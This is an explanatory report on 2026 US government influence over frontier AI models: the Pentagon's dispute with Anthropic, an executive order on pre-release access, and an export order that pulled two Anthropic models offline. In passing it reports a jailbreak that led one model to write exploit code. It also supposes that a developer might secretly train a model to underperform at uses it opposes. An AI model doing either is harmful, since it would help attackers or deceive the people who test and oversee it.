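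Anthropic shares findings with other developers, cloud companies and authorities "where appropriate". A critique from Fudan University mentions the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, as a channel for action against unauthorised distillation. Sharing can expose a campaign that uses several providers, but it can also pass one company's mistake on to the others.

Some information reaches the authorities through more formal routes. Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American clearinghouse, in the first half of 2026. US agencies can ask Anthropic to preserve a user's data for 90 days while they seek the legal authority to obtain it. Anthropic publishes the number of national security demands it receives only as a range, after a one-year delay. The range for 2024 was 0 to 99, so there may have been none. Its transparency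 page gives no count of the intelligence it volunteers to governments.

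## When a company limits what a government may do with its model

Anthropic can monitor how most customers use Claude and close their accounts, but it can't do either for copies on the classified systems of the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. After Anthropic gives the model to the department or one of its contractors, it can't see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Its only limits on military use were terms in a contract. The department tried to remove two of those terms, and the resulting dispute led to a federal ban on Anthropic's products and two lawsuits.

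### From security clearance to ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Since March 2025 the Defense Department has had Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security work. Anthropic obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Its policy for military users was looser than its commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person deciding to.

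In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform. The department asked for the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the department. Amodei thought Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law didn't address.

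On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services, so Anthropic was now asking for an exception to a general rule. The Pentagon has said it doesn't intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, the dispute was mostly about who decides how Claude may be used. But a later secretary could change the department's intentions more easily than a signed contract.

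Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that the department's other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the government. Alternatively, he might force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions by invoking the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence. On February 26 Amodei said publicly that the company could not "in good conscience" agree.

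The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation, adding that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Several agencies blocked Claude within days. On the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." The formal letters reached Anthropic later that day.

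### What the designation does

A supply-chain-risk designation lets the Defense Department exclude a supplier from certain purchases, including as a subcontractor. Hegseth relied on two laws. One, from 2010, addresses the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national-security system, such as one used for intelligence, military command or weapons. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, addresses the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product.

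A designation can affect companies that have never dealt with the Pentagon. If a small software firm builds Claude into a program that a defence contractor supplies for a covered system, the contractor must replace that program or get the firm to remove Claude. On March 5 the department's chief information officer went further, giving officials 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all department systems and telling them to add the prohibition to current and future contracts.

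Under the 2010 law, the secretary can't decide what other agencies buy or stop a contractor from using Claude in unrelated work. An aircraft maker, for example, could legally keep using it in its marketing department. Hegseth's announcement prohibited even that, but government lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised the ban. The 2018 law also provides for wider exclusion orders, but the government had issued none against Anthropic when the law firm Wiley wrote *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* in the spring.

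The announcement still led more than 100 companies to contact Anthropic with concerns. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least ten times the maximum value of its Pentagon agreement. Its revenue grew in the following months, but by then a court had suspended the measures, so the growth doesn't show that the threat was harmless.

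Critics objected that the government had taken powers meant for covert sabotage and used them in an open disagreement with an American company. The department's 2012 instructions for applying the older law described the threat as coming from "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". The usual process for barring a contractor gives it notice and a chance to respond, but the 2010 law replaces this with internal checks, which are better suited to dealing with a foreign spy agency than with a domestic supplier that has a security clearance.

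### The two lawsuits

Anthropic sued on March 9 in both California and the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington where challenges under the 2018 law must go. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on almost all its claims on August 27. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the 2010 law's definition of a supply-chain risk.

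The only analysis behind the designation was a four-page memo by Michael, dated one business day after Hegseth's announcement. The department's regulations required a risk assessment from its under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time, wrote it instead. His main concern was that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. In court, the government stopped relying on that concern and argued that Anthropic might sabotage a future version. Lin noted that the department tests each version before using it and decides when to install it.

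She also thought it inconsistent for the government to call Anthropic a threat after considering the Defense Production Act, which would have treated the company as essential. But a product can be essential even if its maker is unreliable, which weakens her point. A more serious problem for the government is Hegseth's offer in February to drop the threat against Anthropic if it signed. The government told the court that it feared secret sabotage whatever the contract allowed, and a signature would not have removed that danger.

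The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite conclusion about the 2018 law. In April it refused to suspend the designation, citing an active military conflict, and on September 25 it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would change Claude's design to prevent uses the department considered authorised and necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

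CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in the case, explains the majority's reading of the law in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). The majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, with or without a bad motive, so only Anthropic's conduct mattered. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant deceptive acts by "nefarious actors". She warned that on the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a supply-chain risk simply by being willing and able to enforce restrictions that the department finds unreasonable.

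The wording of the two laws partly explains why the courts disagreed, because Anthropic fits "any person" more easily than "an adversary". The wording doesn't explain why they also disagreed about the Constitution. The D.C. Circuit said Hegseth had not violated it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The request was still pending in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant it, because that court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive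 in three major cases since 2018. While the request is pending, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it. The California ruling rejected the wider boycott and the government-wide ban.

Other parts of the government had meanwhile become interested in Anthropic's Mythos model. By April, according to news reports that Lin cited, NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun deploying it.

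### What other developers accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement to supply its models for classified work within hours of the ban on Anthropic. The extracts it published allow "all lawful purposes" but restrict some of the uses Anthropic had refused. The models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control. After public criticism, OpenAI added a term prohibiting intentional use of the models for domestic surveillance of Americans.

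OpenAI's restriction on weapons depends on rules that the government can change. If the department stopped requiring human control of a weapon, and no law required it, the restriction would no longer apply, whereas Anthropic's prohibition would have remained. But OpenAI arranged to run the models in the cloud with its own safeguards and to involve staff with security clearances, so it could block some requests itself. Anthropic, by contrast, had to rely on the department to keep its promises. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei, whose company was losing the work that OpenAI had just won, called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater".

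In February 2025, Google dropped its public pledge not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. The Information reported in April 2026 that Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful government purpose". The contract reportedly states that the models should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But it gives Google no right to veto lawful operational decisions. Elon Musk's xAI accepted all lawful uses for classified work, according to Axios, and has published no comparable exceptions.

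None of the three has published its full contract, so outsiders can't tell how much protection the exceptions provide. Some OpenAI and Google employees supported Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit in their personal capacities.

### Microsoft and the Israeli military

Microsoft also restricted a foreign military customer. In August 2025 the Guardian, working with two Israeli publications, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. In September the company's president, Brad Smith, said that an internal review had found evidence supporting parts of the report, and that Microsoft had disabled certain storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

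Microsoft could do this because it hosted the services, but it acted only after journalists investigated. It said it relied on its own business records and did not look at the customer's data. The Guardian reported that the unit had already moved the recordings elsewhere, so the withdrawal may have done little to stop the surveillance. Microsoft continued to provide cybersecurity services to Israel. Israel could take its business to another company, but it had much less power over Microsoft than the US government has over Anthropic, whose other customers often depend on federal contracts.

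### Who should decide

The case for leaving the decision to the government has four premises:

1. In a democracy, elected officials and those they appoint answer to the public for how the military fights and gathers intelligence.
2. Nobody elects the executives of an AI company.
3. A supplier that prohibits a lawful use takes part of the decision away from those officials.
4. The law already forbids the uses that a democracy has decided to rule out.

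It follows that a supplier should either accept all lawful uses or give up the contract. Michael supported the third premise with his account of a December 2025 meeting at which, he said, Anthropic's leaders told the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception. An officer under attack can't wait for a company to respond to such a request.

The strongest reply concerns the fourth premise. American agencies have bought location records from commercial data brokers without a warrant. Few people worried about a database too large for analysts to read, but a model could turn it into profiles of millions of people before Congress considered whether to allow it. Officials also often decide in secret what the law permits. The third premise is doubtful too, since Hegseth said he had many other vendors, and Amodei had offered to help the department move to one. Even if all four premises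 are true, they only justify ending the contract, which Lin said the department was free to do. They don't justify interfering with Anthropic's other customers.

The supplier's case also has four premises:

1. A company may normally choose what it sells and for which purposes.
2. The developer knows its model's weaknesses better than the buyer does.
3. Someone who knowingly supplies a tool for a wrong or dangerous use shares responsibility for the result.
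4. The buyer knew the terms when it signed and can go to another supplier.

The best reply is that frontier models have few suppliers and that buyers can't see what developers have trained into them. If only one company had a model good enough for a military task, then by refusing, it would decide what the country's forces could do. A developer might also train a later version to perform badly at a use it opposed, and the buyer's tests might miss this.

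Anthropic's hidden safeguards in Fable 5, which it made visible only after users objected, make that fear more plausible. Fable 5 was a commercial model, and the June episode came too late to justify a designation made in March. But it showed that Anthropic was willing to weaken a model's answers secretly for reasons it believed were good. The department therefore has a legitimate interest in knowing what a supplier has done to a model. It could protect that interest by testing more strictly, securing a right to inspect how Anthropic trained the model, or choosing a different supplier.

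The two arguments conflict less than the dispute suggests, because a government can decide how its forces operate while a company decides what to sell them. The arguments conflict directly only if the government insists on having that company's model. Using the Defense Production Act to compel the sale would at least have made the courts decide whether Congress had given the president that power.

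### Why suppliers rarely refuse

The government usually doesn't need to compel anyone. In *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, Tillipman (2026) points out that the government is the largest buyer, writes the rules and controls access to federal business. Executive Order 14409, the June order on pre-release testing, disclaims any licensing requirement, but she argues that procurement could still make participation compulsory in practice and describes three ways this could happen.

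Congress could make participation a condition of federal purchases. It did something similar when it required agencies to buy technology that people with disabilities could use. Many vendors then made their commercial products accessible too, because maintaining two versions cost more.

The executive branch could add conditions to contracts without a new law. After an order against "woke AI", the Energy Department introduced a clause on unbiased AI, made compliance a condition of payment and applied the clause to subcontractors at every level. In a June 2026 memorandum, the president directed defence and intelligence agencies to end contracts, where the law allows, with companies that show a pattern of conduct inconsistent with the memorandum's AI policies. This applies even when the company is a subcontractor.

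The least visible way is for an individual agency to give bidders credit for joining a voluntary scheme. A company that stays out may lose the contract to one that joins, and the agency can later make joining a minimum requirement. FedRAMP, the government's security programme for cloud services, began as guidance, became a practical requirement for selling to agencies, and eventually became law.

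Contractors pass these conditions on by demanding matching promises from their suppliers, because they can face heavy penalties for falsely certifying that they meet a contract's terms. A model developer may therefore have to accept government terms from a commercial customer without signing a government contract.

Suppliers do resist. Tillipman recounts that industry pressure slowed a Pentagon cybersecurity scheme for years, and that the executive order's period for government access fell from 90 days to 30 after technology leaders objected. But contractors usually argue over the terms rather than give up the customer. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the order. They had seen what happened when a developer refused the Pentagon, although they may also have wanted to help shape the testing rules or prevent stricter ones.

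The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year to Anthropic, or about 2% of its annual sales in September 2025, so losing it would not have put much pressure on the company. The government's leverage came mainly from businesses that bought Claude and also wanted federal work. A developer that depended on the Pentagon for most of its revenue would have been far less able to refuse.

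## Early government access and the choice of trusted partners in the United States

The US government can use procurement to influence models that developers already sell. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, invites developers to show the government their strongest models before releasing them to anyone else.

The order came about two months after Anthropic announced Mythos and its ability to exploit software flaws. As the White House prepared the order, some officials compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", referring to the US agency that must approve new medicines before companies can sell them. According to Tech Policy Press, both the final order and an earlier draft, which the White House shelved in May, rule out that kind of mandatory approval.

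### What section 3 sets up

The early-access scheme is in section 3 of the order, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The section assigns the work to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and gives them 60 days.

The agencies first have to develop a classified benchmark for AI models' cyber capabilities and set a threshold. A model that reaches the threshold is a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes the final decision after consulting other officials. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) points out that this gives the decision to an intelligence agency instead of a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Because the benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, a model that could help someone design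 a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not reach the threshold.

A developer that wants to take part asks the government whether a model it is still developing qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model "to other trusted partners". Under the order, these partners receive the model after the government and before the public, although Fortune (2026) describes the process as a review of up to 30 days before launch. The order doesn't limit how long partners can have the model before its public release, so the public could wait much longer than 30 days.

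The government's access is subject to "appropriate" conditions on confidentiality, security, intellectual property and use, which the order leaves to the framework. The conditions on use matter because the NSA also spies on foreign governments. For up to a month, the agency could have a model that finds software flaws while the companies that would repair them don't yet have access to it. The order doesn't settle whether the agency may exploit the flaws it finds.

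The developer can also "collaborate" with the government to select the trusted partners. The stated aims are to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure. Another section directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models "where appropriate". But the order doesn't define a trusted partner or give criteria for choosing one, and it has no procedure for when the developer and the government disagree.

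Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The disclaimer doesn't stop officials from using other laws, such as export controls, to require a licence. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created a licensing system without a statute authorising it, and that the courts would have blocked an attempt. If so, the president gave up very little by including the disclaimer.

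The order also gives reviewers no power to demand changes or delay a release if a model alarms them. They would have to persuade the developer or find authority in another law.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Two weeks later, OpenAI was ready to launch its GPT-5.6 models, the strongest of which is Sol. The company had planned to open them to everyone, but on June 26, OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) announced that it would limit the preview to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request.

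TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* attributes the request to concerns at two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology. The administration reportedly believed that a gradual release would let intelligence agencies identify threats before criminals or hostile governments could use the models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also discussed GPT-5.6 with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick two days before the launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

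Accounts differ on how much control the government had over the list of partners. OpenAI wrote that it had "shared" their participation with the government, which could mean only that it gave officials their names. But Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that the government had to clear customers first, and TechSpot described case-by-case approval. If OpenAI only had to report its choices, it still controlled the list, whereas a clearance requirement would have given officials a veto over each customer.

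OpenAI accepted the arrangement but said that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those defending computer systems. It called the preview a short-term step and the "strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks".

Officials asked for the restriction five weeks before the agencies' deadline for the benchmark, when they were not yet required to have an agreed way to measure the danger. In OpenAI's own tests, Sol did not reach the company's "critical" level for cyber risk. It found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some building blocks for an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI acknowledged that such tests can't cover every way people might use a model.

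Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, told Politico that the result was an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", according to PYMNTS. He blamed officials who didn't hire the experts they now needed because they had dismissed the risks. Khan may not be a neutral critic of the Trump administration, but OpenAI also complained that companies and the government were working without settled standards.

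On July 8, Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported that the government had cleared the models for a broad launch. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing unit, had examined them, and OpenAI had sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. The public may learn less about such tests in future. Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model reviews while agencies carry out the order.

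### Gold Eagle

Section 2(d) of the order also called for a clearinghouse for software flaws. The White House launched it on July 14 under the name Gold Eagle, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). When several organisations scan the same program with AI, they can waste time on the same flaw and overwhelm the people who maintain the program. Gold Eagle is supposed to coordinate the scans, confirm the flaws, decide which are most urgent and distribute the repairs. The White House's announcement, *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Unprecedented Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026), describes this work but doesn't mention approving anyone's access to a model.

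Later that week, CNBC reported, citing sources, that Anthropic and OpenAI would also need explicit government approval for the partners in Project Glasswing and Daybreak, their programmes for security work. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* adds that, according to one source, Gold Eagle would put the White House in charge of these approvals. In response, a White House official denied that the government approves AI releases and said that companies take part voluntarily.

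The denial and the report can both be true, because the official was talking about releases and CNBC's sources were talking about who gets a model early. Under section 3, officials can help choose partners without approving a public release. Anthropic's later practice also gives CNBC's report some support. By October, the company was reviewing every application for its highest cybersecurity tier with the US government, though that is a narrower role for the government than approving every partner.

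Gold Eagle's part in this is more doubtful. The order covers the clearinghouse and the choice of partners in separate sections and doesn't connect them, although the same three agencies have a role in both. The claim that officials who coordinate scans use Gold Eagle to decide who holds the best scanning tools rests on anonymous sources, though these officials have an obvious interest in that decision.

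### An unpublished framework

The agencies met their deadline of August 1. Two days later the White House announced that the framework was finished but did not disclose its contents. Constantin (2026) notes in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the benchmark and thresholds are classified but the framework itself is not. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had reviewed a draft in late July and sent edits, according to a Politico report that Fortune cites.

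On August 4, White House staff went through the finished text of the framework with invited companies. Most public information about its contents comes from *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), for which Axios spoke to people briefed on those meetings. By their account, the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national-security risks, but doesn't clearly define either criterion. During the 30-day review, the model would stay in a high-security environment that limited which employees could use it and kept detailed logs of who did. Officials from several agencies would take part. They encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form, since an early version might not show the finished model's capabilities.

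The exemption for open-weight models is not in the order. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) point out in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that these models do not yet match the best American ones, so the exemption may do little harm for now. The framework also reportedly rules out restricting open models after their release. That is realistic, but nobody can recall downloaded weights, so a review before release is more valuable for an open model than for a closed one. Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that officials at the August meeting said they were considering an extension to open-weight models.

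The White House told the companies that it would not publish the framework. It also told them that it would hold a public event to promote the framework, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026).

Five Democratic senators wrote to the administration in August to urge it to release the framework's text. More than two dozen groups from the left and right did the same in September, and their letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), warned of a loss of public trust. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI safety framework* reports that the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued four federal agencies, complaining that they had disclosed almost nothing about how they select companies or what legal authority they rely on. The framework was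 still unpublished in mid-October, and in early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about it.

There are good reasons to keep the benchmark secret. A developer that knew the test questions could train a model to score just below the threshold, and attackers could learn which skills the NSA fears most. Neither reason applies to the rules on who may take part or how officials choose partners.

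Secrecy also favours the large developers. A company that has seen the framework can build the required secure storage and logging while it trains its next model. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the White House largely left smaller and open-source developers out of the preview. The exemption reduces the harm to those that build open models, but a small developer with a strong closed model would have to prepare for rules it had not seen.

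### What trusted partners gain

The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* suggests that trusted-partner status may be "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". Partners get a head start on repairing their own software. A security company can also build products around the model and have them ready to sell when its competitors first get access. If officials admit only one of two rival companies, they give that company a commercial advantage, whatever their reasons.

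The government gains a valuable benefit that it can grant at no expense to itself. Companies that hope for early access have a reason to stay on good terms with the White House, even if no official asks them to. This is a simple form of Strange's structural power. It may extend to allies too, because Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) found it unclear whether foreign governments could qualify as partners. The European Union declined to comment, and Britain did not respond.

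Without public criteria, an organisation that officials turn down can't tell whether it needs better security or better political connections. It also can't use the order to challenge the decision in court, because under section 5 the order creates no enforceable rights. Anthropic's criterion for Project Glasswing, the number of people an attack could harm, was rough, but outsiders could argue that a particular water company met it.

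The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes a hypothetical case in which officials secretly give the Republican National Committee early access before an election and refuse it to the Democratic National Committee. The think tank, which is aligned with the Democrats, presents no evidence that this has happened. If officials did choose partners for political reasons, outsiders would struggle to discover it without a published list of partners or criteria for selecting them.

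### Licensing in practice

Adam Conner, who oversees technology policy at the Center for American Progress, accused the government of "de facto" licensing in the center's August article and again in October in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026), on the legal site Lawfare. In August he argued that no single step amounts to licensing but that together the steps do. The government sets the standard, influences who gets a model early, and told OpenAI when it could release GPT-5.6 to everyone. The export order against Anthropic showed other developers what might happen if they did not cooperate.

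Some free-market critics share part of this concern. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects that a secret testing regime conflicts with the rule of law and could become as prescriptive as licensing. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports a different objection from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, who warns that restricting America's best models undermines the president's own strategy of beating China.

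The administration answers that companies decide for themselves whether to take part. Strictly speaking, this is correct. A licence is permission to do something the law otherwise forbids, and the order doesn't forbid anyone to release a model. Conner's argument depends instead on what a developer expects to happen if it refuses.

The evidence about OpenAI's expectations is mixed. A source told Axios that the company had been working with the administration on the release since before the action against Anthropic, so fear of similar treatment can't fully explain its cooperation. But OpenAI said publicly that it disliked the arrangement and accepted it as the best route to a broad release, which suggests it expected a longer delay if it refused. The administration's case would be much stronger if a leading developer had turned down such a request, released its model and suffered no consequences.

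If this is licensing, developers are in some ways worse off than under a formal system, because a licensing statute would normally give them published criteria and a way to appeal. Conner nonetheless accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and he wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, subject to court review.

Other critics think the order is too weak. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that a government benchmark for dangerous capabilities is what a workable mandatory system would need, but that the order rules out such a system. A developer that distrusts the government, or wants to launch before a competitor, can decline the review. Semafor reports a worry in the industry that companies left out of the briefings may not volunteer because they know too little about what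 they would be joining.

The scheme also does nothing about foreign developers. Joseph Hoefer, an AI specialist at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, says in Axios's *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the scheme "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese open models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3.

Critics who call the scheme coercive and critics who call it toothless can both be right, because it affects developers differently. Anthropic and OpenAI sell closed models to customers around the world, and an export order can cut off much of that business in a day, so refusing a White House request is risky for them. A developer in China, or one that has already published its weights, faces much less risk. The government's influence over a release therefore depends on how much it can hurt the developer, which may have little to do with how dangerous the model is.

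## The June 2026 export order against Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export-control law to make Anthropic withdraw two models the company had already released, although Executive Order 14409 gives officials no power to block a model.

### From release to recall

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected Glasswing partners on June 9, 2026. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours before the launch trying to get past Fable 5's safeguards. Freifeld and Shepardson, in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, cite a person close to the company who said the government had approved the release.

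Within days, researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way around the safeguards (a "jailbreak"). They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Reddie (2026) writes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that the finding reached officials through Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. Officials telephoned Anthropic about it on Friday, June 12, and at 5:21 p.m. the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

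The order was an is-informed letter, which tells one named company that it needs a licence for stated transactions. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the Commerce Department keeps these letters private and has sent them fairly regularly to companies that sell chips or chip-making equipment to China. Those letters usually concern particular buyers, but this one required a licence before Anthropic sent or released either model "to any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic failed to comply.

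The order still allowed Anthropic to serve Americans. But it took effect immediately, and the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models kept running. Britain's AI Security Institute, which had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards, was evaluating the models when it lost access.

Anthropic's technical staff then met officials almost every day. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions.

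On June 26, Lutnick sent a second letter. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the letter removed Mythos 5's licence requirement for organisations named in an annex and their foreign employees. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the annex names more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

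Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, came back first, while Fable 5 stayed under the order. This makes some sense because Mythos 5 had a short list of known users, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable 5, and officials doubted the safeguards meant to make open access acceptable.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on July 1. Mythos 5 did not return to all its earlier users at once. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to serve foreign partners, but its announcement, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), said it was still coordinating with the government to expand access to the model for domestic and international Glasswing partners.

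### What Anthropic promised

*US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) describes the terms in Lutnick's withdrawal letter. Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, to tell the government about malicious activity, and to work with it on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

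Anthropic said it had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. For future models that significantly advanced capabilities relevant to national security, it promised to give designated agencies early access to the model and its safeguards, and to have its staff help them run tests. It also promised to notify the government of serious jailbreaks, share its threat reports before publishing them, join the clearinghouse for software flaws, and provide a "significant compute allocation" for government testing and research. Finally, it said it would work towards a shared, voluntary security standard for the industry.

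Some of this continued nearly two years of earlier cooperation, so the export order did not cause all of it. Although Executive Order 14409 leaves early access voluntary, Anthropic had now promised it to a government that could restore the licence requirement by sending another letter.

Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a standard for scoring jailbreaks. A jailbreak would score higher the more it added to what users could already do with existing tools, the more kinds of attack it helped with, the less effort it took to turn into an attack, and the easier it was to find. No such standard existed on June 12, when officials had to decide whether Amazon's discovery justified an emergency order.

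### The two legal grounds

Outsiders could examine the order's legal basis only after Bloomberg published the letter on June 16. Lutnick cited section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which authorises interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Freifeld and Shepardson that the department had never used this power.

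He also cited section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which the Bureau of Industry and Security administers under the act. The section lets the bureau tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up with military intelligence in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave this concern a factual basis. The law firm is less sure that the law covers a model or a customer's use of one.

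#### A model as controlled technology

The Export Control Reform Act defines technology as information, such as an engine design, that is necessary to develop, produce or use something else. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 covered model weights, which a developer can send abroad as files. The June letter instead named the "Claude Mythos 5 Model" and "Claude Fable 5 Model". Mayer Brown says that if the models themselves were the controlled items, the department was treating a model, and not its weights or source code, as controlled technology for the first time. Lutnick didn't identify any controlled item that the models were necessary to develop, produce or use.

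#### Access as an export

The bureau's opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 had treated remote access to software as outside export control if the provider transferred no technology or source code. Companies had relied on those opinions, which were still on the bureau's website in June 2026. The Remote Access Security Act would also hardly be necessary if the department already had authority over remote access.

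The order depended on the deemed-export rule for foreigners inside the United States, and that rule applies only to a "release" of technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the bureau wrote in 2016 that potential access is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. Someone who sends Fable 5 a prompt sees an answer, but not the weights, architecture or code.

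According to the essay, the department will probably reply that distillation makes access equivalent to release. In response, the essay compares a model to object code, the form of a program that computers run. Engineers can sometimes recover source code from object code, yet the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports. The comparison may understate the problem, since Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of collecting millions of answers. But an order meant to prevent distillation would limit how many answers a customer could collect, rather than stop a Canadian programmer from asking even one question.

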